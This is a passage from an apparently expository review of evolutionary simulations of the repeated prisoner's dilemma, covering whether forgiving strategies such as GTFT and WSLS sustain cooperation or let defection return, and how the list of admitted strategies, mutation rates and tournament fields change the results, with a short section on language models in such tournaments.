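The three fixation probabilities explain why. A lone defector has a reasonable chance of taking over a population of unconditional cooperators (ALLC), however large the population is. When players make mistakes, so does a lone ALLC player among TFT players, who lose half their potential payoff to feuds. But the chance that a lone TFT player takes over from defectors falls exponentially as the population grows, so a large population can still fall into defection but is much less likely to get out. TFT has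 to make up about 1 per cent of the population before selection favours it, which is one player in a population of a hundred but a hundred players in a population of ten thousand.

In a smaller population, escaping from defection is easier, but ALLD still dominates. Baek and colleagues modelled 100 players with an error rate of 1 per cent and the four deterministic reactive strategies: ALLD, TFT, ALLC and anti-tit-for-tat. Although a TFT mutant's chance of taking over from defectors, 0.013, is slightly better than a neutral mutant's, the population spends 61.9 per cent of the time at ALLD. They attribute this to a small asymmetry in how many players each strategy needs to gain an advantage. One is enough for ALLC among TFT players and for ALLD among ALLC players, but TFT needs two among defectors.

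Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, allowed every reactive strategy, including all degrees of forgiveness. At each step, one mutant with a random strategy enters a population of identical players and either takes over or dies out. The populations spent most of their time near ALLD or GTFT, and moved between the two. Imhof and Nowak also ran "knock-out" experiments, removing individual strategies to see what each contributed. They concluded that TFT is a weak catalyst for cooperation, while ALLC is a strong catalyst for defection. This supports the claim that unconditional cooperators cause the collapse. It also means TFT matters less to the recovery than the cycle above suggests, presumably because many other fairly strict strategies can take its place.

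LaPorte and Nowak simplified this process so that they could solve it exactly. A mutant that earns more than the residents replaces them at once, and occasionally a mutant replaces them regardless of payoff. If these random replacements happen once in ten thousand steps, the population cooperates more than it defects only when the benefit b is more than about 4.4 times the cost c (c/b < 0.225). The requirement drops to about 3.4 times if the simulation excludes strategies that cooperate more after an opponent defects than after it cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, defection would be more common in both cases, even though GTFT can resist defectors at those payoffs.

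### The cost of keeping watch

Reciprocators are also at a disadvantage because, unlike unconditional cooperators, they have to observe and remember what the opponent does. Most models ignore this. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined what happens if TFT players' payoffs are slightly reduced in every round to account for it. They used replicator dynamics with ALLC, ALLD and TFT, an infinitely long game without mistakes, and Axelrod's payoffs.

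When monitoring doesn't reduce TFT players' payoff, almost every starting mixture ends with no defectors and some mix of TFT and ALLC. These two strategies then earn the same, so their shares stay constant in an infinite population but would drift in a finite one. When monitoring reduces the payoff even slightly, ALLC players earn more than TFT players by the amount of the reduction, and ALLC's share rises steadily instead of drifting. With these payoffs, defectors gain once ALLC players outnumber TFT players, and then they take over the whole population. Halving the reduction doubles the time ALLC needs to reach half of the population but doesn't change the result.

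Feuds have a milder effect than a penalty for monitoring opponents. In the same three-strategy setting, with mistakes but without that penalty, Baek, Yi and Jeong found endless cycles instead of a takeover by defectors. Feuds lower TFT players' payoffs only when they meet each other, whereas the monitoring penalty applies against every opponent.

GTFT players would also incur this cost, and it could matter more for them than mistakes do. At q = 1/3, ALLC has an initial advantage of only 0.018 per round. A monitoring cost of 0.02, which is 2 per cent of the cost of cooperating, would more than double that advantage. ALLC would then spread to 100 per cent of the population instead of stopping at 73 per cent.

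Mutation can prevent the final collapse. Toupo and colleagues let one strategy mutate into one other and tried all six possible combinations. In each, some small mutation rates and monitoring costs produced a stable cycle through all three strategies. In one example, with a mutation rate of 8 per cent from ALLD to ALLC and a monitoring cost of 0.04, defectors were rare except for brief spikes. For some of these settings, the population could also end up almost entirely ALLD, depending on where it started. But when every strategy could mutate into every other, some mutation rates and costs led the population to the cycle from any starting point. Toupo and colleagues suspect that such cycles exist for every pattern of mutation, but they have not proved it.

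### Whether forgiveness is to blame

The evidence so far supports the claim that cooperative populations of reciprocators are eventually lost, but it doesn't show that forgiveness causes the loss. In the models of Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, cooperation collapses without any generous players, because ALLC replaces TFT directly. In any finite population where every mutant can appear, every strategy, including ALLD, eventually gives way to others. Judging the effect of forgiveness therefore requires comparing how much of the time populations cooperate when generous strategies are available and when they aren't.

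Imhof and colleagues briefly report this comparison. They calculated how much time a population of 10,000 spends at each of four strategies: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. Then they added GTFT with one of three degrees of forgiveness. The next table gives the share of time the population spends at ALLD, with c = 1.

| Benefit b | Without GTFT | With GTFT, q = 1/10 | With GTFT, q = 1/3 | With GTFT, q = 1/2 |
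|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 36% | 95% | 98% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 46% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the two lower benefits, adding a mildly forgiving strategy reduces defection by about two thirds. The population spends 63 per cent of its time at GTFT when b is 1.5, and 67 per cent when b is 2. A more forgiving version reduces defection little or not at all at b = 1.5, where the ceiling on forgiveness is one third. Stewart and Plotkin's stricter limit for robust strategies fits the results better than this ceiling. In a large population, that limit is 0.125 at b = 1.5 and 0.2 at b = 2, so only q = 1/10 meets it at both benefits. At the higher benefits, GTFT makes no difference because WSLS takes over almost completely.

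These figures are strong evidence that forgiveness by itself does not let defection return. But GTFT had a fixed q of one tenth, so forgiveness could not increase gradually. The only more lenient mutants played ALLC or WSLS, which forgives by a different rule. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a population that can adopt any q, since each small increase makes the next one possible.

Baek and colleagues tested this by comparing the four deterministic reactive strategies with the full range of probabilistic ones. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only a little, players cooperated more with probabilistic strategies available, because generous reciprocators could keep defectors out for considerable periods. Cooperation ended when strategies close to ALLC spread by drift, much as in Nowak's large populations. When cooperating reduced the payoff a lot, players cooperated slightly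 more with only the deterministic strategies. The limit on forgiveness is lower in that case, so generous mutants are rarer and more likely to give way to overly lenient ones. Strict reciprocators also appear less often among random probabilistic strategies, whereas with only four strategies, one in three mutants in a population of defectors plays TFT.

Baek and colleagues also calculated which reactive strategy weak selection favours most. It is a generous one only when the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation, c/b, is below one quarter. Between one quarter and two fifths, it is a strategy that always defects after its partner cooperates and occasionally cooperates after its partner defects. Above two fifths, it is unconditional defection (ALLD).

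All of these simulations assume that each possible mutant is equally likely to appear, whatever strategy the residents play. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption with other plausible patterns of mutation and found less cooperation. The simulations may therefore overestimate how long a population spends at GTFT.

### Adding generosity to reputation

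A more direct way to test forgiveness is to add some generosity to an existing rule and see whether cooperation increases. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) did this in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. They studied cooperation based on reputation, which is called indirect reciprocity because players respond to what others have done to third parties. In their model, two players meet at random, and one of them, the donor, decides whether to help the other. Other players observe the decision and judge the donor as good or bad.

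Schmid and colleagues used the "leading eight", social norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had identified as able to sustain cooperation. All eight treat it as good to help someone with a good reputation and as bad to refuse, but they differ in how they judge a donor who meets someone with a bad reputation. The norms work well if everyone shares an opinion of each player. In Schmid and colleagues' model, players form their own opinions and misperceive 5 per cent of the actions they observe, so they come to disagree.

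Schmid and colleagues tried two kinds of generosity. Under assessment generosity, an observer who should judge someone as bad sometimes judges them as good. Under action generosity, a donor who should refuse to help sometimes helps anyway. They first looked at fixed populations of 90, split equally among the norm L1, ALLC and ALLD, with a generosity of 5 per cent.

| | L1 players who see another L1 player as bad | L1 players who see a defector as good |
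|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity makes both kinds of misjudgement more common. A player who privately decides that a defector is good helps that defector, and also thinks badly of everyone who rightly refuses to. This creates new disagreements among cooperators. Action generosity avoids this because others can see the generous act, but L1 players then sometimes help people they know to be defectors.

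The researchers then let players copy more successful norms, in populations of 50 with b = 5, c = 1 and rare mutations. In each simulation, players could choose between ALLC, ALLD and one of the leading eight. With L1 and no generosity, the population cycled much as in the tit-for-tat models. ALLC spread among the L1 players, ALLD replaced ALLC, and L1 replaced ALLD. L1 accounted for 30 per cent of the time, ALLC for 4.3 per cent and ALLD for 65.8 per cent.

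Generosity affected two steps of this cycle in opposite ways. It made L1 slightly better at resisting ALLC, because L1 players cooperated more and left ALLC less of an advantage. It also made L1 less likely to take over from defectors. For L1 the second effect was larger, but the balance differed between norms:

| Norm | Without generosity | With action generosity | With assessment generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
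| L1 | Norm 30%, ALLD 65.8% | ALLD rises to 67.0% | ALLD rises to 78.6% |
| L2 | Norm above 50% | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| L7 | Norm 24.3% | Norm rises to 27.4% | Less cooperation |
| L3, L4, L5, L6, L8 | Cooperation does not evolve | No improvement | No improvement |

L7 is the only norm that benefits from generosity, and cooperation is highest when its players help about 8 per cent of the people they would normally refuse. Even then, ALLD remains the most common outcome. Generosity still tended to reduce cooperation when Schmid and colleagues varied the error rate, the benefit and the share of actions that players observe. But it increased cooperation in populations where everyone followed the same norm, so a researcher who studied only those populations would have reached the wrong conclusion about how generosity affects evolution.

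These results don't transfer directly to tit-for-tat. Under most of the leading eight, helping someone with a bad reputation can damage the helper's own, so a generous player pays the cost c and may also lose future help. A GTFT player pays only c, because the opponent always counts the generous move as cooperation. Schmid and colleagues give this difference as the likely reason generosity helps simple reciprocators but not players with more complex norms. The trade-off between resisting ALLC and invading ALLD does carry over, since GTFT faces it too.

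### Blocking the first step

If unconditional cooperators make it easier for defectors to invade, a strategy that stops unconditional cooperators from spreading should last longer. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) does this by exploiting them, so a mutant that always cooperates earns far less than the WSLS residents and selection removes it.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund simulated mutation and selection in a varied population of probabilistic strategies. Their earlier experiment with a hundred strategies had not included mutation. WSLS did better than they had expected. Mutation repeatedly introduced strategies that could make a cooperative population vulnerable to indirect invasion, and WSLS resisted such invasions better than TFT.

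WSLS can establish itself only if cooperation is profitable enough. Imhof and colleagues proved that when only ALLC, ALLD and WSLS are available, a large population ends up at WSLS if selection is weak and b is more than 3c. Under strong selection, b must exceed about 3.6c. The 3c threshold comes from comparing payoffs in a population split equally between WSLS and ALLD. A WSLS player earns b − c against other WSLS players and −c/2 against defectors, while a defector earns b/2 against WSLS players and nothing against other defectors. The WSLS player therefore does better on average if b exceeds 3c.

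Adding TFT lowers the benefit WSLS needs to 2c at any strength of selection. TFT players invade the defectors, and WSLS players then replace the TFT players, so WSLS never has to overcome a majority of defectors. It only has to resist them once it is established, and a benefit above 2c is enough for that. When b is 2, the population spends 92 per cent of the time at ALLD and 6 per cent at WSLS. When b is 2.5, it spends 3 per cent at ALLD and 97 per cent at WSLS. It spends almost no time at TFT in either case.

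Baek and colleagues found a similar reversal when players could use any of the 16 deterministic strategies that respond to both players' last moves. At a low cost of cooperation, the population spent 26.0 per cent of the time at WSLS and 10.9 per cent at ALLD, compared with about 6 per cent at each if payoffs had made no difference. Under stronger selection, WSLS reached almost 100 per cent. Cooperation can therefore last so long that its eventual loss hardly matters. But when the cost exceeded half the benefit, the population spent 26.6 per cent of the time at ALLD and 7.8 per cent at WSLS. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives the same minimum benefit for WSLS, b = 2c, when mutations are rare, and a higher minimum for reactive strategies.

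Probabilistic versions of WSLS can also become more lenient over time, even though WSLS players can keep unconditional cooperators out. Such a player follows WSLS except after mutual defection, when it cooperates with some probability x instead of always. If x is low enough, the player resists both ALLC and ALLD, even at costs of cooperation where WSLS itself would fail. But players with a low x take a long time to return to cooperation after a mistake. A mutant with a slightly higher x recovers sooner, earns more and spreads, and its successors are easier for defectors to exploit. Baek and colleagues found that, as a result, probabilistic strategies did no better than deterministic ones when the cost of cooperation was low.

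## The case that the result depends on which strategies the simulation admits

In Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak's calculations, a large population that can use only ALLD and TFT plays TFT almost all the time. Adding ALLC makes it play ALLD instead, and adding a mildly forgiving GTFT to a slightly longer list of strategies can cut defection by about two thirds. Neither addition changes the payoffs or the way successful strategies spread. On this view, whether generosity helps cooperation depends on which strategies the modeller allows to appear and how often each one does.

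### Why no strategy is stable without mistakes

The theoretical basis for this view is a proof in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987). A pure strategy has no random element, so if nobody makes mistakes, two players with the same pure strategy always play the same sequence of moves. A mutant can play that sequence too and still differ from the residents in how it would respond to moves that never occur. It earns the same as the residents, so selection doesn't remove it.

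Whether such a mutant spreads depends on which other strategies are present. If a third strategy makes one of the unusual moves, and the mutant scores better against it than the residents do, the mutant becomes more common relative to them. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that every pure strategy is vulnerable in this way if the game is likely enough to continue after each round.

In their example for TFT, suspicious players help tit-for-two-tats to spread. The result reverses if the third strategy instead defects in every second round. Against that strategy, tit-for-two-tats earns 0.5 per round in the running example (b = 3, c = 1), while TFT earns 1.

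Other researchers extended the proof. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes 15 years of papers showing that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy when players have long-term relationships.

### What mistakes change

Boyd himself found an exception in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs. Every part of a strategy therefore gets used, so any difference between a mutant and the residents has consequences. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the single best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

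ALLD passes this test, because a player who cooperates with someone who will defect regardless loses c and gains nothing. WSLS passes in the running example if the probability of another round is above one half. TFT fails, because a TFT player whose opponent defects by accident would do better to overlook it than to start a cycle of retaliation.

GTFT can't pass the test at any level of forgiveness. Forgiving at random is a best response only if forgiving and retaliating earn the same, and then neither is the only best response. So in a very large population with mistakes, ALLD and WSLS can each resist any rare mutant the modeller adds, but how GTFT fares still depends on which strategies the simulation includes. The test doesn't predict which stable strategy a population will reach.

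### A chain of indirect invasions

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) examines how populations leave an equilibrium in games without mistakes. In the indirect invasions it studies, the first mutant earns exactly as much as the residents and spreads by drift. In the paper's examples, populations move from cooperation to defection and back. The figures below are averages per round for b = 3, c = 1 and an expected length of four rounds.

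1. Everyone plays TFT and earns 2. A lone defector would earn only 0.75.
2. ALLC players also earn 2, so their number drifts. Once they exceed 56 per cent of the population, a defector earns more than 2. If few TFT players are left by then, defectors take over.
3. Everyone plays ALLD and earns 0. Suspicious TFT players, who defect first and then copy, never meet any cooperation to copy, so they earn 0 too and their number drifts.
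4. Once suspicious players exceed 26 per cent, it pays to cooperate in the first two rounds and play TFT afterwards. Such a player loses 1 in the first round against a suspicious player, but the two then cooperate for the rest of the game.

The newcomers and the suspicious players eliminate the defectors and settle at a ratio of about five to one. In this mixture, ALLC players earn exactly what the newcomers earn, so ALLC players can spread by drift and the cycle can start again. If the population in step 1 had played GTFT with q = 1/3, defectors would have needed only 33 per cent of ALLC players instead of 56 per cent.

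Each step requires a particular mutant. Without ALLC on the list, the TFT population would have been safe from this invasion, and without suspicious TFT, the defectors would have been safe too. But García and van Veelen report that if the list is unrestricted and the game is long enough, a population can leave any equilibrium. There are always neutral mutants that fail to punish some deviation nobody has tried, if the population is cooperative, or that would respond to an offer of cooperation nobody has made, if it consists of defectors.

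To see whether this happens in practice, they simulated players as finite-state automata, machines that cooperate or defect depending on their current state and change state in response to the opponent's moves. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state follows. The number of states had no upper limit, so any automaton could eventually appear. Every run began with defectors, and one mutation occurred per 10,000 individuals per generation.

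Average payoffs repeatedly rose and fell with cooperation. García and van Veelen wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, and used it to show that large populations spent almost all their time at equilibria. They then classified how populations left these equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

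They conclude that more sophisticated players can't escape the cycle, because every strategy has neutral mutants. This would apply to adaptive rules as much as to TFT. They think the amount of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated those strategies are.

The argument is convincing for games without mistakes, but mistakes remove most of the neutrality it relies on. Although the simulations admit an enormous range of strategies, they leave out GTFT because the automata never act at random. And even if cooperation always breaks down eventually, the population may still cooperate most of the time.

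### Which mutants can arise

Two simulations can admit the same strategies and still differ in how often each one appears. Suppose a population switches between strategies A and B, and mutations are rare. The time it spends at A relative to B is then

(rate of mutation from B to A × A's fixation probability) / (rate of mutation from A to B × B's fixation probability)

Even if defectors are ten times as likely to take over from reciprocators as the reverse, the population will spend more time at reciprocity when mutations from defection to reciprocity are more than ten times as common as mutations the other way. García and Traulsen point out that a suitable ratio of mutation rates can therefore outweigh any disadvantage in payoffs, as long as selection isn't infinitely strong. Lowering both mutation rates by the same factor doesn't remove this effect, because it depends only on their ratio.

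They tested the effect on the eight deterministic strategies that respond to the opponent's last move. Each strategy consists of three instructions. The table shows four of the eight.

| Strategy | First move | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | C | D |
| Suspicious TFT | D | C | D |
| ALLD | D | D | D |

In one version of the simulation, a mutant was equally likely to have any of the other seven strategies. In the other, a mutation changed just one of the three instructions. The game, payoffs and selection process were the same in both.

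When all mutations were equally likely, TFT was by far the most common strategy unless selection was very strong. When mutations changed one instruction at a time, ALLD overtook TFT under much weaker selection, and the population spent less time cooperating.

The table suggests why. An ALLD player's offspring can no longer play TFT, because that takes two changes. None of the three possible single changes helps among defectors. The best one produces suspicious TFT, which earns no more than ALLD and so has to spread by drift. By contrast, ALLC can turn into ALLD through three single changes, each of which selection favours in a long game. The first makes the player defect after its opponent cooperates, the second makes it also defect after its opponent defects, and the third makes it defect on the first move as well.

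García and Traulsen note that Imhof and Nowak had found the same effect among probabilistic reactive strategies, which include GTFT. Cooperative strategies became less common when mutants resembled their parents. The usual assumption that all mutants are equally likely therefore seems to favour cooperation.

But it is hard to know which assumption is realistic. Genes don't encode strategies as three instructions, and a person who experiments with a new strategy may change several parts of it at once. The result also depends on how the strategies are coded. If two of the eight strategies swap codes, the most common strategy under strong selection is one that defects once and then always cooperates.

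### Choosing the list by rule

If the list of strategies matters this much, modellers need a way to choose it other than picking the ones they find interesting. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, also by García and Traulsen, proposes three principles. A model should include every strategy that needs the same information and computing ability as those it already has. It should describe the interaction in enough detail to show which actions are possible. And it should fit established facts about how people or animals behave.

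The usual list of ALLC, ALLD and TFT violates the principle of equal ability because it leaves out the other five strategies in the set of eight. The list also favours cooperation. If payoffs had no effect, the population would spend two thirds of its time at ALLC or TFT, where everyone cooperates. With all eight strategies, this share would be one quarter.

García and Traulsen compared short and long lists in three games:

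| Game | Short list | Longer list | Effect of the longer list on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | ALLC, ALLD, TFT | All 8 rules that use the opponent's last move | Modest fall |
| Group project with punishment | 4 strategies | 9 strategies | None under strong selection |
| Group project with punishment | 4 strategies | 24 strategies | Collapse |
| Helping by reputation | 4 strategies | 64 strategies | Collapse |

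In the group project, players can contribute, take a share without contributing, or stay out for a small fixed payoff. On the short list of strategies, only contributors can punish, and they punish only those who take without contributing. In experiments, some people who don't contribute punish those who do. Allowing this brings the list to nine strategies and doesn't undermine cooperation. Cooperation collapses only when those who stay out can also punish and be punished, which brings the list to 24. A modeller can't choose between these lists without knowing the situation. If the project is a hunt, for example, people who stayed at home may not know who contributed.

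In the reputation game with the short list of strategies, players can choose whom to help, but they all judge reputations by the same norm. In experiments, people use different norms. When each player can also have any of 16 norms, players with different norms often behave alike and earn the same payoff. The norms then drift until they no longer protect cooperation.

The relevant result for tit-for-tat is the modest fall, which is reassuring because cooperation based on reciprocity still evolves with all eight strategies. But none of the eight forgives at random, so the comparison doesn't test generosity.

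The principles also don't lead to a single correct list of strategies. Baek and colleagues studied four reactive strategies and 16 strategies that use both players' last moves, and each set is complete for its level of memory. Yet ALLD was the most common strategy in the smaller set, while WSLS was the most common in the larger one when cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly. The modeller still has to decide how much players remember and whether they can act at random.

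### Results that don't depend on a list

Some findings don't depend on which strategies a simulation admits, because they cover every possible opponent. Stewart and Plotkin's proof that moderately generous strategies are robust under weak selection is one of them, though it doesn't rule out indirect invasions.

*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) examines whether a strategy can win against any rival from a reasonably large range of starting shares in games with mistakes. Neither ALLD nor Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, meets this standard.

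The proof for Grim uses a rival strategy that differs only in overlooking defections in the first round. If one of two Grim players makes a mistake in that round, both defect for the rest of the game, while two players using the rival strategy would go back to cooperating. When the game is very long and mistakes are very rare, the rival can take over from a tiny initial share. This supports the claim that some forgiveness is necessary, but a comparison with one rival doesn't show how much forgiveness a mixed population can sustain.

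### The same dependence in tournaments

Tournament results also depend on the list of entrants, even though tournaments have no mutation. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the scores from Axelrod's first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TFT.) The eight highest-ranked programs were never the first to defect, so they all scored about 600 points against one another. Their order depended largely on their scores against two less cooperative entries. TFT scored 597 points against each, while the program FR, which ranked seventh, scored 307 and 207.

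Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and let the group winners play a final. TFT won only 11 per cent of these contests, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. TFT tied for last place when the field was limited to the eight programs that never defected first.

TFT's victory in the second tournament was more secure. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tournament for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and ran it 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. TFT won 63 per cent of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen that came third in 1980 won 31 per cent, so with a different random seed this adaptive version of TFT could have won the original tournament. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT, but it can break cycles of retaliation, and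 every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems to be random or mostly defecting.

Knight and colleagues also added newcomers from the 209 strategies in the Axelrod library that had not taken part. They tried every group of one to four newcomers, which made nearly 79 million tournaments, and used scores from 250 repetitions to reduce the role of luck. TFT won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. TFT is therefore hard to beat as long as most opponents come from the original field. That field was very cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75 per cent, partly because the entrants knew that TFT had won the first tournament.

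Larger changes to the tournament removed TFT from the top:

| Tournament | Winner | TFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original field | TFT in 63% of repetitions | Usually first |
| Original field plus the entrants of a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin | A generous zero-determinant strategy | Fourth |
| All 272 strategies | A strategy trained by an evolutionary algorithm | Below 16th |
| Original field with 1% errors | A program that cooperates in 61% of rounds | Below tenth |

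In the tournament with Stewart and Plotkin's entrants, GTFT with q = 1/3 came third, just ahead of TFT, so generosity helped even without errors. When all 272 strategies competed, neither TFT nor GTFT reached the top 16, and the leaders did well partly by exploiting weaker players.

The result with errors is more surprising, because errors are the usual reason for recommending forgiveness. In the original field, errors favoured programs that cooperated less than average. The winner's cooperation rate was 61 per cent, compared with an average of 65 per cent and 70 per cent for TFT. But Knight and colleagues call this test not entirely fair, since many entrants would probably have added a way to handle errors if the rules had included them. Errors can favour generosity only if enough other players can return to cooperation.

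### Uniform and mixed populations

The effect of forgiveness can reverse when the strategies stay the same and only their combination changes. Turker and Bingol (2024), in *Forgiveness Is an Adaptation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, simulated 126 agents with limited memory. Each agent cooperated with a fixed probability and refused to play anyone it remembered as a defector. When its memory was full, it had to forget an opponent to remember a new one. There were six rules for choosing whom to forget, including forgetting the most cooperative opponent, the least cooperative one or a random one.

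In populations where everyone used the same rule, forgetting defectors was the worst choice for cooperative agents if they could remember less than about three quarters of the population. Forgetting cooperators was much better. In populations that mixed all six rules, the order reversed, and agents who forgot defectors did best at every memory size.

Turker and Bingol explain that an agent who cooperates 95 per cent of the time may happen to defect in its first game. An opponent who remembers this will never play that agent again and so loses a good partner, while one who forgets gives the agent a second chance.

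The two experiments also make different comparisons. In a uniform population, cooperative agents compete with defectors who benefit from the same forgetfulness, while in a mixed one they also compete with cooperative agents who use other rules. Agents who forget defectors also refuse fewer games, which gives them more opportunities to earn. These simulations show that the comparison matters, but they reveal little about how GTFT would evolve, because no agent reproduces and forgetting a defector differs from forgiving a single defection.

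### Tournaments with language models

Language models can change how forgiving they are in response to the other players. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash into a population of 24 with ten classic strategies, including TFT and GTFT. Over five phases, the more successful players gained copies. In one run, they put a random player back into the population in every phase. In that run, gpt-4o-mini cooperated immediately after being exploited 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent in the ordinary run. For gemini-2.5-flash, the rates were 11.0 and 3.4 per cent. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. The extra forgiveness was also not necessarily an improvement, since a random player doesn't reward cooperation.

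Willis and colleagues began a separate line of research in which language models write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. These strategies then competed in populations of 12. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies, aggressive players took over in 2 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the conditions. The lowest figure came from an even starting mix without errors, where chance alone would give 33 per cent. The highest came from a starting mix that was two-thirds aggressive, with 10 per cent errors and a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world situation.

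A second study, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), tested four Chinese models with three prompts each. Cooperative players were the most frequent winners in 6 of the 12 combinations, but in 9 when a different language model translated the written strategies into code.

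## Whether population size and mutation rate decide the outcome

Many of the simulations in which defection prevails have about a hundred players and assume that mutation is extremely rare. Baek and colleagues used both settings when they found that ALLD dominates the deterministic reactive strategies. Two newer studies found far more cooperation with frequent mutation, one of them in much larger populations. But an older study found that frequent mutation leads to defection. If these settings decide the outcome, the simulations in which defection prevails are weaker evidence against forgiveness than they seem.

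### Why simulations assume rare mutation

With rare mutation, researchers can follow one shared strategy at a time and need only each mutant's fixation probability, for which there is an exact formula. Let A(k) be the mutants' average payoff minus the residents' when there are k mutants. If players copy each other with intensity of selection β, a single mutant takes over a population of N with probability

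1 / [1 + e^(−βA(1)) + e^(−β(A(1) + A(2))) + … + e^(−β(A(1) + … + A(N−1)))]

If mutants and residents always earn the same payoff, all N terms in the brackets are 1 and the probability is 1/N. If mutants earn less than residents until they are numerous, some of the terms become very large and the probability is very small.

This shortcut makes the calculation many orders of magnitude faster than simulating every individual, but it excludes situations that could matter for reciprocity. Different mutants can't support each other, and a cooperative population never contains a few defectors for reciprocators to retaliate against. LaPorte and Nowak also use a method with one resident strategy at a time, and they acknowledge that it ignores diversity.

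The shortcut is accurate only if mutation is very rare. In a population of a hundred, a mutant that takes over by drift needs on the order of a hundred generations. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, about a hundred other mutants appear in that time. Mutation may have to be far rarer if several strategies can coexist. For that case, *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) suggests that a rate on the order of e^(−N)/√N is low enough, which for a hundred players is less than one in 10⁴⁴.

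The mutation rate can also change which strategy has the advantage. Antal, Traulsen, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008) proved in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* that, under weak selection, the condition for a strategy to be favoured at low mutation rates differs from the condition at high rates.

### How mutation can help cooperation

In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak simulated every individual and varied the mutation rate. Most of their populations had 100 or 200 players, who could use any reactive strategy. When mutation was rare, players cooperated little if c exceeded half of b. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, cooperation was often high even above that threshold. They note that experiments with people suggest mutation rates far too high for the rare-mutation shortcut to apply.

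Cooperation is highest at intermediate mutation rates. At a rate of 100 per cent, every player picks a random strategy in every generation, and players cooperate in exactly half of all rounds. As the rate falls, cooperation drops almost to zero, then jumps to nearly 100 per cent at a mutation rate of around 10 per cent, and drops again at around 0.01 per cent. For a hundred reactive players, the best rates for cooperation were between 1 and 3 per cent.

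Tkadlec and colleagues reproduced this pattern with just ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. Frequent mutation helps GTFT in two ways. In a population of defectors, it keeps introducing GTFT players, which makes it more likely that enough are present at once to outperform the defectors. In a population of GTFT players, it keeps introducing defectors, who exploit ALLC players more than GTFT players. This gives GTFT an advantage over ALLC, which could otherwise spread by drift.

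A few defectors are enough to give GTFT players an advantage over ALLC players. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, an error rate of 1 per cent) with q = 1/3, ALLC players earn 0.018 more than GTFT players against GTFT opponents, but 0.65 less against defectors. GTFT players therefore do better once defectors exceed about 3 per cent of the population. Selection quickly removes defectors from such a population, so their share stays that high only if mutation keeps supplying new ones. If players made no mistakes, any number of defectors would give GTFT the advantage.

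When mutation is rare, a larger population makes cooperation less likely. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that, with these three strategies, a large enough population spends almost all its time at ALLD, whatever the cost of cooperation or the value of q. With b = 3, c = 1, β = 10 and no mistakes, the fixation formula gives a lone GTFT player with q = 0.1 a probability of about 0.5 per cent of taking over from a hundred defectors. With a thousand defectors, the probability falls to about two in a hundred trillion. But an ALLC player takes over from a thousand GTFT players by drift with a probability of one in a thousand, and defectors then easily replace ALLC.

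Tkadlec and colleagues also ran a version in which the variation isn't inherited: players sometimes use a random strategy in a game but pass on their usual one. This raised cooperation too, though generally by less than mutation did. With the three strategies, such variation could fully replace mutation when c was 0.6 times b, but at 0.7 it never brought cooperation above 50 per cent.

### Populations of up to 100,000

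Tkadlec and colleagues had every player meet every other, which takes 4,950 games per generation with a hundred players and about five billion with a hundred thousand. Nowak made much larger populations feasible by having each individual choose a single partner per generation. Players then copy others by the rule described at the start, based on what they earned in those few games. Letting each individual choose up to a hundred partners made almost no difference.

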